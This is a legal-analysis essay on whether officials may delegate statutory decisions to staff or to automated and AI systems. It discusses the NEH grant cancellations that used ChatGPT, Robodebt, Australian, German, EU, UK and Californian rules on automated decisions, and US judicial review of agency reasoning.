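Landmark Chambers' *The Gerry Adams judgment* suggests that people in government had generally understood officials could act for a minister unless a statute clearly required the minister's personal attention. That understanding may now need rethinking. A department that automates decisions should therefore check its statutes for phrases like "the Secretary of State considers", particularly where someone's liberty is at stake. A court would probably be less strict about a demand for $1,900.

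The evidence in *Adams* was thin. Everyone involved accepted that the junior minister had made the decision, but *The Supreme Court's misunderstanding in the Gerry Adams case* (2020), a critical paper from the British think tank Policy Exchange, points out that the judgment never identifies him. It also notes that, according to the judgment, there was no evidence that the Secretary of State, William Whitelaw, had personally considered the matter. After 47 years, the lack of evidence could mean that Whitelaw never saw the file, or only that no record of it survived. A minister who decides in person needs a record made at the time, for the same reason that Douglas wanted Mitchell's name on the application.

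### Approval after the fact

An official who should have made a decision may try to ratify it later, which means approving an act after someone has done it without authority. Mitchell approved the Chavez wiretap beforehand and only admitted this later, so he did not ratify it.

Ratification would not have made the Giordano wiretap lawful, since the law required approval before the prosecutor applied to the judge. Three weeks after Lindenbaum's approval, Mitchell personally approved an extension of the wiretap. Although Mitchell's approval was valid, White also excluded the evidence from the extension, because the application relied on conversations that investigators had recorded under the invalid first order.

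Even where the law permits ratification, it should count only if the person ratifying knows the material facts. Suppose the AI agent bills 10,000 people before anyone notices that the statute required the Director to decide, and she then signs a memorandum adopting all the demands. If nobody has told her that the agent counted adult children's wages as household income, she has not really approved that choice, and she might have rejected it. A good briefing could explain the choices that affect every file, but it would not include the fact that one claimant's daughter had moved out in March. The Director could not knowingly ratify that claimant's demand without looking at the file.

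A power to reverse decisions is a weaker substitute, at least when the official doesn't use it. Mitchell could presumably have stopped the Giordano wiretap when he returned to Washington, but this did not make Lindenbaum's approval valid. In *Consumers' Research*, by contrast, the agency's consent was enough, however readily it was given. The law required the FCC to keep control over a private company, and an agency can do that through a veto it rarely uses. The wiretap law instead required a named official to judge each application, which an official does not do merely by having an unused veto.

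It also matters who holds the veto. The Constitution's Appointments Clause covers people in continuing government positions who exercise significant authority. The Congressional Research Service explains that, by default, the President must appoint them with the Senate's consent, so that they are accountable to elected officials. If stopping the demands counts as significant authority, the agency can't give the veto to whichever employee supervises the software. And if the statute requires the Director to determine what is fair, even a properly appointed deputy's veto would not be enough unless she may delegate the decision to him.

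## What have courts done when a person signed what a machine produced?

A veto is of little use if the official who holds it believes someone else has the final say. In April 2025 the acting head of the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US agency that funds scholarship, let other people put his name on letters cancelling more than 1,400 grants. He didn't know that they had used ChatGPT to help build the case against many of the grants. On 7 May 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon declared the cancellations unlawful in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. She used emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony to work out who did what.

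### From the statute to the letters

Congress created the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) in 1965 and gave the power to award its grants to a Chairperson, whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent. Expert panels and staff assess each proposal, then a council of 26 private citizens advises the Chairperson, who normally can't approve or reject an application before hearing from the council. Adam Wolfson, a senior NEH official, testified that Chairpersons had followed the council's recommendations more than 90% of the time.

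The statute has much less about canceling a grant. It lets the Chairperson act against a recipient who substantially fails to do what the money was for. Wolfson could recall only "a couple" of cancellations in his roughly two decades at the agency, and those involved people who had broken the terms of their grants.

In early 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) as far as the law allowed. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) reviewed every grant since January 2021 and rated its connection to DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. They recorded the ratings in a spreadsheet, but the review did not lead to any cancellations.

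On 12 March the agency's leaders met Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, who worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a body Trump had set up in the Executive Office of the President. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or managed grants before joining the administration. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay", and sorted the matches into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

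Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those the staff had rated not applicable. He gave ChatGPT each project's short description from the spreadsheet and asked whether the project related "at all" to DEI. The answer had to start with yes or no and give an explanation, in under 120 characters. He didn't define DEI, and he testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

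ChatGPT answered yes for a whaling museum that wanted to make a new pavilion "inclusive", for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, and for a plan to digitise old Boston Pops concerts. McMahon suspected that the chatbot had inferred that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants and had supplied them. The wording of the prompt may be enough to explain the answers. Almost any humanities project involves a culture or a group of people, and the words "at all" meant that even the faintest connection counted. Like the benefits manager choosing between weights of 4 and 19, Fox had decided how to weigh one kind of mistake against another, and he gave almost no weight to flagging a grant wrongly.

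Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings. About 1,477 grants ended up on the lists to cancel, and DOGE spared only about 40 from the Biden years, largely archival projects such as the papers of George Washington. DOGE had marked 1,057 of the cancelled grants as DEI, and it cancelled the other 400 or so because the previous administration had awarded them. If about 97% of the grants were going to be cancelled anyway, ChatGPT's answers can't have changed the outcome for many of them, and seem more often to have supplied reasons for cancelling.

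The lists went to Michael McDonald, the Acting Chairman. Nobody told him about ChatGPT, and he later testified that he didn't think AI was an appropriate tool for choosing grants to cancel. He was reluctant to work with DOGE, and on 31 March Fox wrote to him about "pressure from the top" and asked him to let them know if he was "no longer interested". Cavanaugh admitted under oath that the White House had applied no pressure, and called the message a tactic to speed things up.

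The next day McDonald asked Fox and Cavanaugh to spare any grant whose stated rationale showed no DEI component, but added, "as you've made clear, it's your decision". They rejected his recommendation. DOGE staff wrote the letters, typed McDonald's signature and sent them from an address outside the agency.

The standard letter of 1 April mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT. It told grantees that the agency was redirecting its money to further the President's agenda and that their grants failed to comply with their terms, though DOGE had not checked compliance for any of them. It gave McDonald's email address for urgent questions, but he didn't know why many of the grants had been terminated.

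### The record that left out ChatGPT

The grantees sued, and at first the government gave the court an administrative record of 27 documents, all from the NEH. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, a case summary, gives the number as 23.) The documents didn't show what criteria anyone had used to select the grants, who had applied them, or that AI had played any part.

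On 18 December 2025 McMahon ruled that the government's first record was not the "whole record", which has to include whatever the decision-makers considered, directly or indirectly. She ordered the government to search DOGE's files too. In January 2026 it produced about 3,700 more documents, which revealed the keyword searches and the use of ChatGPT. She later wrote that the government had misrepresented the first record as complete.

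The government's account of who decided also affected what it disclosed. If McDonald had made the decision, the agency's own papers might look like the natural place to search, and the two outsiders would be only advisers whose notes hardly mattered. Naming the signer as the decision-maker can therefore hide both the machine and the people who used it. An order to trace the material back to its source, whoever produced it, avoids this.

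McMahon also let the grantees question McDonald, Fox and Cavanaugh under oath. The last of the *Morgan* rulings normally stops challengers from asking officials how they reached a decision, and the government wanted the court to keep to the written record. McMahon regarded the case as mainly about free speech, and she thought such questions entirely appropriate in free speech cases. The questioning made a difference. In July 2025, before any of this evidence came out, she had found that the grantees were not likely to succeed in showing that DOGE lacked authority. Ten months later she ruled for them on that point without a trial.

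They were also lucky that Fox had kept ChatGPT's answers in a spreadsheet, next to the descriptions that prompted them. The DOGE team had also used Signal, a messaging app, and some of those messages had been deleted automatically. McMahon declined to penalise the government for this, because the grantees had won without the messages and hadn't shown that anyone meant to deprive them of evidence. If the ChatGPT exchanges had also disappeared, the court would have had a list of grants marked yes or no and little way to tell where the marks came from.

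### Who had the power to cancel

McMahon ruled against the government on authority, on free speech and on equal protection. The ruling on authority is the one that concerns delegation.

Congress gave the NEH's funding power to the Chairperson and none to DOGE. The President could not give DOGE that power by executive order, and he didn't claim to in his orders, which directed DOGE's teams to advise agency heads. In a separate case, the government's own lawyers had assured the Supreme Court that DOGE's authority was "purely advisory". So the NEH case depended on whether McDonald had taken advice or followed instructions.

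McMahon found that he had followed instructions. DOGE drew up the lists, overrode his objections, added more grants at the last minute and sent the letters. He decided only to let his name appear on them, and McMahon called his signature "simply a fig leaf".

McDonald had testified that he was "the final decider". This was probably the government's best evidence, since a judge who decides a case without a trial must draw reasonable inferences in favour of the losing side. McMahon discounted the testimony because McDonald's own email contradicted it. McDonald also couldn't explain why DOGE had kept some grants and cancelled others that looked similar.

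An appeal court could see this differently. McDonald held the power and could in theory have refused, and an official who gives in to pressure has arguably still made a decision, if a poor one. But the email is strong evidence against this view. McDonald seems to have thought he could only make suggestions, and its recipients treated him that way.

The court reached this holding because DOGE had no authority to cancel grants, not because it used AI. Fox and Cavanaugh would have lacked that authority even if they had read every application carefully and never used ChatGPT. If McDonald had typed the prompt himself and signed whatever came back, the objection that an outsider had taken his power would not have applied. He might still have lost, because McMahon also read the statute as barring mass cancellations on ideological grounds, and that would apply equally to a list he had written by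 hand.

The case therefore leaves open how carefully an official must check a machine's output before relying on it, which is what many agencies most need to know. The grantees had originally claimed under the Administrative Procedure Act that the agency acted arbitrarily by cancelling grants in bulk, without considering each one. Recent Supreme Court orders had made it doubtful whether an ordinary federal court could hear such claims about grant money. The grantees didn't ask for judgment on that claim, and McMahon didn't decide it. She had extensive evidence that officials accepted AI output unread, but she did not have to rule on whether that alone was unlawful.

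Her reasoning does help in interpreting high approval rates. Earlier Chairs accepted more than nine in ten of the council's recommendations, which might make them look as compliant as McDonald, but she had no objection to that. They could refuse, and they knew experts had reviewed each recommendation. McDonald did not know how DOGE had produced its rationales, and apparently did not know he could refuse. We can learn little from an approval rate without knowing whether the official could refuse and understood how the recommendations were made. This supports Justice Kagan's reluctance to infer a rubber stamp from the FCC's habit of accepting a private company's figures.

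### Whether ChatGPT's answers were right

The First Amendment bars the government from withdrawing a benefit because it dislikes someone's opinions. McMahon found that DOGE had cancelled grants because it thought they expressed a pro-DEI viewpoint, or because it associated them with President Biden. The government may choose its own message, and Congress may decide not to pay for certain activities, but McMahon held that neither exception applied. NEH grants support scholars' own work, and Congress had not excluded the subjects that DOGE disliked. Congress had instead told the agency to support work reflecting the diversity of American culture.

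This holding did not depend on whether ChatGPT had classified a grant correctly. The whaling museum's claim was as strong as the claim over an anthology of fiction about the Holocaust by Soviet Jewish writers, because DOGE cancelled both grants for the viewpoint it thought they expressed. A better model or a careful definition of DEI would have picked out the disfavoured projects more reliably, but the cancellations would still have been unlawful. Accuracy, which agencies often cite to defend automated systems, is no defence when the instruction itself is unlawful.

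ChatGPT's reasoning mattered more to the ruling on equal protection, the constitutional guarantee against unjustified discrimination by race, sex, religion and similar traits. McMahon found that in hundreds of cases the chatbot had answered yes solely because a project concerned a particular group. One such project was a documentary about a massacre of Black Americans during Reconstruction, the period after the Civil War.

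Two projects about veterans come close to a controlled comparison. One planned discussions of the experiences of Chinese American veterans, and ChatGPT classed it as DEI. In the other, veterans and other people in West Texas would have discussed literature about war. ChatGPT classed it as not DEI, giving the reason that it "focuses on veterans". The pair proves little on its own, since the descriptions differed in other ways, but it fits the pattern in the rest of the spreadsheet.

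Fox never told ChatGPT to use race. He testified that he had done nothing to ensure that its interpretation of DEI wouldn't discriminate by race. When lawyers showed him its answer about the documentary, he agreed with it because the film focused on "a singular race". An agency can therefore end up with a racial criterion that nobody wrote down. Something similar could happen with the benefits system that learned to bill people who phone on Mondays, if a harmless-looking pattern correlated with race.

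The government may have a stronger argument on equal protection than on free speech. ChatGPT's labels described the projects' subjects rather than the grantees, so a white historian could lose a grant for studying Black history. McMahon still treated the labels as racial classifications. The Second Circuit is considering this issue on appeal, according to *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, a case page by the Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group.

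### The government's attempt to blame the chatbot

The government also suggested that any discrimination between viewpoints was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and chosen what to look for. Fox had copied the answers word for word into the lists, and neither he nor the government's lawyers could name one grant that he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT. McMahon compared the government's argument to that of a lawyer who files a brief full of invented cases and blames the software, an excuse courts don't accept.

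She gave two kinds of reason here, and another case might involve only one of them. Some concern what DOGE did before ChatGPT answered, such as choosing the question, and others concern what Fox did with the answers. If an AI agent sent its own letters in the overpayment case, only the first kind would apply, because nobody would copy or adopt anything before a demand went out. Her phrase suggests that choosing and instructing the system would be enough, but she didn't have to decide that because Fox had both instructed ChatGPT and adopted its answers.

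She also held the government responsible for answers that Fox could hardly have expected. He presumably didn't foresee that his prompt would catch a collection of Roman laws. We can still reasonably say that a person authorizes only the output they could have foreseen, but responsibility has to extend further. Otherwise an agency could reduce its liability by knowing less about its software.

Under McMahon's opinion, a government can be fully answerable for a decision that nobody with the power to make it ever made. The cancellations were valid only if someone entitled to make them had done so, and McDonald's typed name on the letters couldn't establish that or turn DOGE's decision into the agency's. Fox's copying did turn ChatGPT's answers into the government's, because to decide whether the government had violated the grantees' rights, McMahon needed to know only whether it had acted on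 the classifications.

McDonald, Fox and Cavanaugh had to explain themselves, but the consequences for them were mostly reputational. McMahon's judgment imposed no personal penalty on them, and she awarded no damages. She ordered the government to withdraw the letters and notify everyone who had received one. She did not order it to pay, because claims for money under a federal grant may belong in the Court of Federal Claims.

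The government appealed on 6 July 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, and the case was still pending in late August. The government had argued throughout that the dispute was about contracts and belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. If the Second Circuit agreed, it could overturn the judgment without discussing ChatGPT.

### An arbitrator who did have the power

On 22 April 2026, two weeks before McMahon's ruling, the Quebec Superior Court quashed the arbitration award with the invented sources, in *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*. The arbitrator was entitled to decide the dispute and issued the award himself.

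The judge inferred from the invented authorities that the signer had delegated his judgment to an AI system. The inference is reasonable, because anyone who had weighed those authorities would have tried to read them and found that they didn't exist. If the signer hadn't weighed them, it is hard to see what he contributed to the reasoning that relied on them.

It isn't conclusive, though. An arbitrator might make up his mind after listening to both sides and then ask a chatbot to write the reasons. He would have reached the conclusion himself, but the chatbot would have invented the justification. From the award alone, a court could not easily distinguish him from an arbitrator who had let the chatbot choose the winner. The losing party would have a strong complaint in both cases, but only the second arbitrator would have handed over the decision.

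The judge left room for arbitrators to use AI in minor ways. The case also concerns private arbitration, where the arbitrator is supposed to decide personally. An agency head can usually rely on staff, so a court might be more tolerant if she relied on software for the same work. The ruling would apply most naturally to an official whom a statute requires to decide personally.

The two courts found different failures. In New York, McDonald had the power to decide, but other people chose the grants. In Quebec, the arbitrator had the power to decide, but the reasoning in his award was not his own. AI was therefore irrelevant to McMahon's ruling on authority but central to the Quebec judgment. The remedies differ too. Reading every file would have done the grantees little good unless McDonald was also able to refuse. The arbitrator was already free to reach any result, but he needed to do the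 reading.

The caseworker who approves benefits demands in batches of 400 may well be entitled to make the decision, like the arbitrator. But she couldn't say why one household is on the list and the household next door isn't, just as McDonald couldn't explain his choices. McMahon took McDonald's inability to explain the choices as evidence that somebody else was making them, and she could name those people. At the benefits agency, there may be no such person. A court might then treat the decision as the manager's, since the manager chose the AI agent and wrote its instructions.

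Or it might conclude that nobody had decided whether recovery was fair. That would help a claimant facing a $1,900 demand, because the statute allows recovery only where it is fair, and no one would have determined that it was. But if a claimant had received a letter cancelling her debt, the agency could use the same reasoning against her and say that nobody had decided to cancel it. An agency should not be able to choose between these accounts after seeing which one saves it money.

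It could avoid the problem by making sure the caseworker really can stop a demand and by keeping evidence that she does. The government lost in New York partly because it had no such evidence. McDonald's objections changed nothing, and Fox apparently never disagreed with ChatGPT. A caseworker who has held back 12 of 400 demands, and noted why each time, is in a much better position than McDonald was to claim that the decision was hers.

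## What do statutes on automated decisions require of the human?

An agency has less room to choose between these accounts if a statute settles whose decision the demand is. Without such a statute, a court may find that nobody made a decision. An Australian court found this in *Pintarich* (2018), where a computer-generated letter appeared to waive interest that no tax official had decided to waive. Some legislatures avoid this by treating the computer's decision as an official's. Others bar computers from making certain kinds of decisions, or specify how much a person has to contribute.

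### Treating the computer's decision as an official's

In Britain, section 2 of the *Social Security Act 1998* lets either an official or "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible" make benefit decisions for the Secretary of State. The section covers the Act that contains the main rules on recovering overpaid benefits, so a claimant couldn't have a repayment demand set aside merely because no official had made it. Where the law lets a contractor make a decision, the contractor's computer may make it too.

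The officer has to be responsible for running the computer, but not necessarily for what it decides. Someone who makes sure the program runs every night arguably qualifies without ever having read the rule about rent. Section 2 doesn't require the department to name this officer or to tell the claimant that a computer made the decision.

*Good decision making*, an article in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, warns that too little human oversight could still make such decisions unlawful, because the department may have fettered its discretion. Officials do this when they apply a fixed policy and refuse to consider whether a case is exceptional. According to *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), by the legal charity JUSTICE, the department says it doesn't make automated decisions and only automates "rules-based processing steps". But if one of those steps works out household income,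 the official may have nothing left to do except send the letter.

Australia's Migration Act goes further than the British section, which accepts that the computer made the decision. Section 495A, which dates from 2001 according to LSJ's *Computer says no*, lets the Minister arrange for computer programs to make decisions "under the Minister's control", as the immigration department told the Senate in *Question Taken on Notice* (2012). The Minister "is taken to have" made whatever decision the program makes, even though the Minister may have been unaware of it at the time.

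A deeming provision treats a computer's decision as a named official's. This helps the claimant because she knows whose decision to challenge, and the agency can't tell her that there was no decision. But the provision can attribute a decision to an official even if nobody judged her case. Under the *Carltona* principle, an official's decision also counts as the minister's, but there an official has at least considered the matter.

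### Robodebt and the Australian law that followed

In the second half of the 2010s, an automated scheme, Robodebt, demanded money from Australians who had received benefits. It compared the income they had reported with annual figures from the tax office. Where it had no fortnightly figures, it spread the year's income evenly over 26 fortnights, although people's entitlement depended on what they earned in each fortnight.

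Suppose someone earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits. Averaging would spread her $13,000 over the whole year, at $500 a fortnight. She would seem to have earned that much while claiming, and the scheme would bill her for benefits she had been entitled to.

A Royal Commission found the scheme unlawful in 2023. According to the University of Technology Sydney (2026), the scheme affected half a million people, and addressing the injustice cost taxpayers about $2 billion.

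Australian social security law already had a deeming provision, which Services Australia, the agency that pays the benefits, lists in its guidance as section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999. But the provision can't make a debt valid when there is no evidence for it. If the program's calculation counts as the Secretary's own, the Secretary has still relied on an average that doesn't prove anything about a particular fortnight.

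The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation and a body to audit automated decisions, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The government accepted the recommendations, some only in principle, and consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025. In July 2026 it was still promising to develop a framework, according to Pollock's *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026). In September, Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a bill. It would generally bar agencies from automating discretionary judgements, according to the summary on OPAX (2026), a site that tracks Australian bills. Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026) reports that the government was unlikely to support the bill.

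Meanwhile, Parliament had taken the opposite approach in a law passed on 19 August 2026. It amended the Act that governs the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for people with disabilities. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) explains that the CEO of the scheme's agency may arrange for computer programs to take certain decisions, including ones that involve exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. The law treats the result "for all purposes" as the CEO's own action. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, counted 46 provisions in Australian Acts by 2024 that let a computer decide, but knew of none that expressly extended to discretion.

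According to the memorandum, a program can make an evaluative decision only after the CEO publishes an instrument that lists particular circumstances and the outcome that always follows from each. The circumstances must be objective enough for a program to detect, and any case outside the list goes to a person.

In the overpayment case, the CEO could list the circumstance "repayment would leave the household with less than its monthly rent", with the outcome that recovery is never fair. An AI agent that read each file and formed its own view of fairness would not comply, because the law lets a computer exercise discretion only after a person has turned that discretion into rules. The system that weighs a wrongful demand four times as heavily as a missed overpayment would not comply either, since it acts on a probability and not on circumstances that the CEO has listed.

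Brennan and colleagues object that this defeats the purpose of discretion, which is to deal with people whom the rules don't fit. Sending unlisted cases to a person answers only part of this objection. A household might keep enough for its rent and match a listed circumstance in which recovery is always fair, yet need the same $1,900 for a funeral. The program would not refer that case to a person.

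The CEO can replace a computer's decision with a better one but can't delegate that power. Brennan and colleagues expect a bottleneck and point out that the CEO has no duty to consider a request. The department says the agency processes over 660,000 payment claims a day. If one in a thousand were decided wrongly and everyone affected asked the CEO to step in, the CEO would have about 44 seconds for each request in an eight-hour day. The University of Technology Sydney's comment says that in visa cases, where an override replaces internal review, officials use it only in highly exceptional circumstances. But people keep their existing rights to have a decision reviewed, and the revised bill made clear that the CEO may personally review a decision the computer made in the CEO's name.

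Breaching the safeguards also has weak consequences. The CEO must take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that the program does only what the CEO could lawfully do, and notices must tell people that a computer made the decision. If the CEO neglects either duty, the decision is still valid. The department defends this as necessary for certainty when a program makes thousands of decisions a day, and notes that courts can still review each one. But proving that the CEO had never tested the program would not help a claimant unless she could also find a legal error in her own case.

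A participant might get more help from the rules on debt that the Senate added, which the department summarises in *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026). The agency must tell her that a debt exists and why, and give her 28 days to respond. It must then tell her whether it intends to recover the money, and how and why it decided. Under these rules, someone in the Robodebt example could have used the 28 days to send in her payslips. The rules apply whether a person or a program calculated the debt.

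### Keeping discretion away from the computer

In a comparison of national laws, Ferrari Zumbini's *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* notes that since 2017 Germany has allowed fully automated decisions only where no discretion is involved. Section 35a of the German Administrative Procedure Act requires that another legal provision permit the automation and that the authority have neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. Discretion here means a choice about what to do once the facts are clear. A margin of judgement is room to decide whether a vague condition is met, and courts largely accept the authority's answer, as they do with exam marks.

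Section 35a might not stop a program from deciding whether it is fair to recover the money, even though fairness seems to call for human judgment. The German benefits statute requires the agency to recover the money where recovery is fair, so the agency has no choice once it finds that it is. German courts also normally decide for themselves what a vague legal term means. In principle, then, each case has one right answer, even if a person would find it hard to say what that answer is.

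A benefits demand would fall under section 31a of Book X of the Social Code, Germany's provision for social law, rather than section 35a. Section 31a allows full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. The authority must also consider relevant facts that the claimant supplies and the automated process would have missed. Section 31a suits the overpayment case better, since deciding whether an adult daughter's wages count towards the rent seems a good reason to involve an official. But if a program sorts the files, an official sees the case only when the program detects that reason.

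Laws in Catalonia and Andalusia draw a line like the one in section 35a. Conticelli, in *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, reports that they suggest only decisions without discretion may be fully automatic. Her main example shows that this limit offers little protection. In a hypothetical case based on Dutch experience, a restaurant owner applies through a government platform for a bonus to offset pandemic losses. The criteria are fixed in advance and leave little room for judgement. The platform rejects her application as ineligible, gives no reason and doesn't let her correct the form. She may have lost the bonus because of a typing mistake that nobody would discover.

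An agency can also satisfy a ban on automating discretion by exercising the discretion earlier. Ferrari Zumbini observes that officials increasingly do this when they design the algorithm. If the agency head replaces "fair" with the rule about rent, a program can apply that rule without exercising discretion. This is acceptable if the agency head had the power to make the rule and claimants can read it. It is worse if a contractor settles the question in the software, because the decision will look just as mechanical.

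### Deciding whether a person was really involved

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. The word "solely" gives agencies an obvious way to avoid the rule by having someone press a button at the end.

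The EU's Court of Justice made a related evasion harder in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the borrower would have no protection, because the lender couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, would not count as having made the decision.

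If a contractor scored households and a caseworker approved the resulting list in batches of 400, the contractor's scoring would probably count as the decision under this ruling. The scoring would then be lawful only if a statute authorized it and protected the people affected.

Britain inherited Article 22 and then relaxed it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Such decisions are now generally allowed, with tighter limits where they rely on sensitive data such as health records. The person affected must be told about the decision and be able to comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. The claimant could receive a fully automated demand and only afterwards get someone to look at her lease. The Act also lets a minister make regulations specifying when human involvement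 counts as meaningful, and these could either accept batches of 400 or rule them out.

California's privacy regulator has defined human involvement in more detail. A person counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the system's output, reviews and analyses that output along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The rules apply to businesses and not to government agencies, and businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions must comply from January 2027.

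The Californian test would be useful to a public agency because it separates failures that need different remedies. The caseworker with 400 demands may well understand the system and have the authority to stop a letter, but she doesn't analyse anything. Australia has had the reverse problem in aged care. Brennan and colleagues describe a tool, introduced in 2024, whose results human assessors must accept. The assessors could study every file for an hour and still fail the test, because they can't change the result. By March 2026 people had made 834 requests for review.

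In the United States, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office sets rules for federal agencies' use of AI. Under it, AI is "high-impact" if its output is a "principal basis" for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or their access to government services. The overpayment system would qualify even with a caseworker's click, because the output would still be the main reason for the demand. The agency would have to test the system, train its operators, provide suitable human oversight and give people a timely human review. However, the agency decides what oversight is suitable, and its chief AI officer can waive the requirements. The memorandum is also an instruction to agencies, not a statute, so the claimant probably couldn't enforce it in court.

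The EU's AI Act adds duties for the developers of such systems and the agencies that use them. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits, which covers the overpayment case. Under Article 14, the developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Another article requires the agency to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses like this one.

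Article 14 therefore concerns what an overseer is able to do. An agency could buy a system with a good stop button and employ a trained caseworker who never presses it. She would fail the Californian test, which requires actual analysis, though that requirement doesn't ensure that anyone does the analysis.

The tests also give different results for a conscientious reviewer. Suppose the caseworker spends four minutes on each file, has the power to refuse, and stops two demands out of 400. California's rules would count her as involved. Under the *SCHUFA* ruling, a court might still find that the agency draws strongly on the score, since the outcome follows the score 99.5% of the time. That seems harsh if she agrees with the system because it is usually right. The approval rate can't show whether that is her reason, but a note on each file that she compared the repayment with the rent on the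 lease would show that she relied on something besides the score.

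## How can people check a delegate that knows more than they do?

A judge who knows nothing about benefits can't redo the caseworker's assessment, but she can check a note on the file to see whether it covered the lease. American courts have treated expert agencies in much the same way since the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. They leave most judgments about science, engineering and money to the agency, and examine how it reached them.

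Judge David Bazelon of the D.C. Circuit defended this approach in a 1976 nuclear power case that Bell cites. He thought judges were not competent to weigh highly technical evidence and would improve agencies' decisions more by focusing on procedure than by studying the subject in depth. Caputo likewise describes procedure as a way to make up for knowledge courts lack.

The Supreme Court reversed the ruling in Bazelon's case two years later, in *Vermont Yankee*, and told judges not to invent procedures that Congress had not required. Judges therefore need a basis in a statute or the Constitution for each check, and that basis is firmer for some checks than for others.

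For most binding rules, the Act requires notice and comment, which means the agency must publish a proposal, let anyone respond in writing, and explain the basis of the final rule. The Act requires much less when an agency makes an ordinary individual decision, so someone billed for $1,900 depends more on other statutes, due process and what a court can learn afterwards.

### The record and the reasons

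The Act requires courts to review the "whole record", so the judge in the humanities-grant case could order the government to complete it. If an agency could leave out unfavorable documents, almost any decision would look reasonable.

The agency's reasons must also be the ones it relied on when it made the decision. The U.S. Supreme Court set this rule in *Securities Comm'n v. Chenery Corp* (1943). Managers of a utility holding company had bought shares in it during a reorganisation, and the Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let them convert those shares on the same terms as other investors. The Commission relied on principles that judges had developed for people in positions of trust, but the Court found that those principles did not support the order. The Commission might have made other findings that would have justified the order, but the Court considered this immaterial because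 a court must judge an order on the grounds that the record shows the agency relied on.

The Commission then reconsidered, "recast its rationale, and reached the same result", as the U.S. Supreme Court put it when it upheld the second order in 1947. The managers lost their case despite having won a point of law, but the Commission had to commit itself to a reason, based on its own experience with reorganisations, that later litigants could cite against it. Likewise, if a benefits agency's lawyer thinks of a better reason for a demand after the claimant sues, the agency has to make the decision again.

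*Chenery* doesn't require courts to check whether an official's stated reasons are sincere. Courts normally presume that officials considered what they were supposed to, and rarely look behind the reasons given. The Supreme Court made a rare exception in 2019. The Commerce Secretary had said he was adding a citizenship question to the census to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, but the evidence showed that he had decided to add it well before the Justice Department asked for it, and that his own staff had solicited the request. The Court refused to accept a contrived reason, even though the law gave him the power to ask the question.

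### Whether the agency considered what mattered

In 1977 the US Transportation Department ordered carmakers to start fitting airbags or automatic seat belts. Four years later, its car safety agency cancelled the requirement. Carmakers were planning to use automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, mostly belts that people could detach and leave detached, so the agency doubted that the rule would do much good. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court unanimously faulted the agency for not explaining why it didn't require airbags instead.

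The Justices did not need to understand airbags to notice the gap. Under this kind of examination, called hard look review, an agency loses if it ignored an important part of the problem, relied on factors Congress did not want it to consider, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. It must state a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (Pasquale, 2025) quotes this phrase from the ruling by way of a book on automated government. A judge could find a similar gap if a claimant's file contained a lease but the reasons for the demand never mentioned rent.

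Hard look review is less effective when an agency announces one standard and applies another. In a 1998 case that Bell discusses, employers could stop bargaining with a union if they had a reasonable doubt about its support, but the labour board in practice made them prove that it had lost its majority. The Supreme Court held that this violated basic principles of adjudication, however consistently the board did it. Bell argues that a machine learning system does the same thing, because it creates a standard different from the announced one and applies it out of sight. For example, the agency head's rule protects any household that could not pay its rent, but a system trained on old files might protect only those that would fall short by more than $150. Each letter could look reasonable, and only someone who compared many of them would see the real cut-off.

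Outsiders also need the agency's data to point out its mistakes. In the 1970s the Food and Drug Administration set minimum temperatures, times and salt levels for smoking fish, to prevent botulism. Nova Scotia Food Products, a fish processor, objected that the treatment would ruin its whitefish. In 1977 a federal appeals court refused to enforce the rule against the company, partly because the agency had not disclosed the scientific data it relied on, so nobody could criticise it during the comment period. The agency had also failed to answer the objection that the treatment would make whitefish unsellable.

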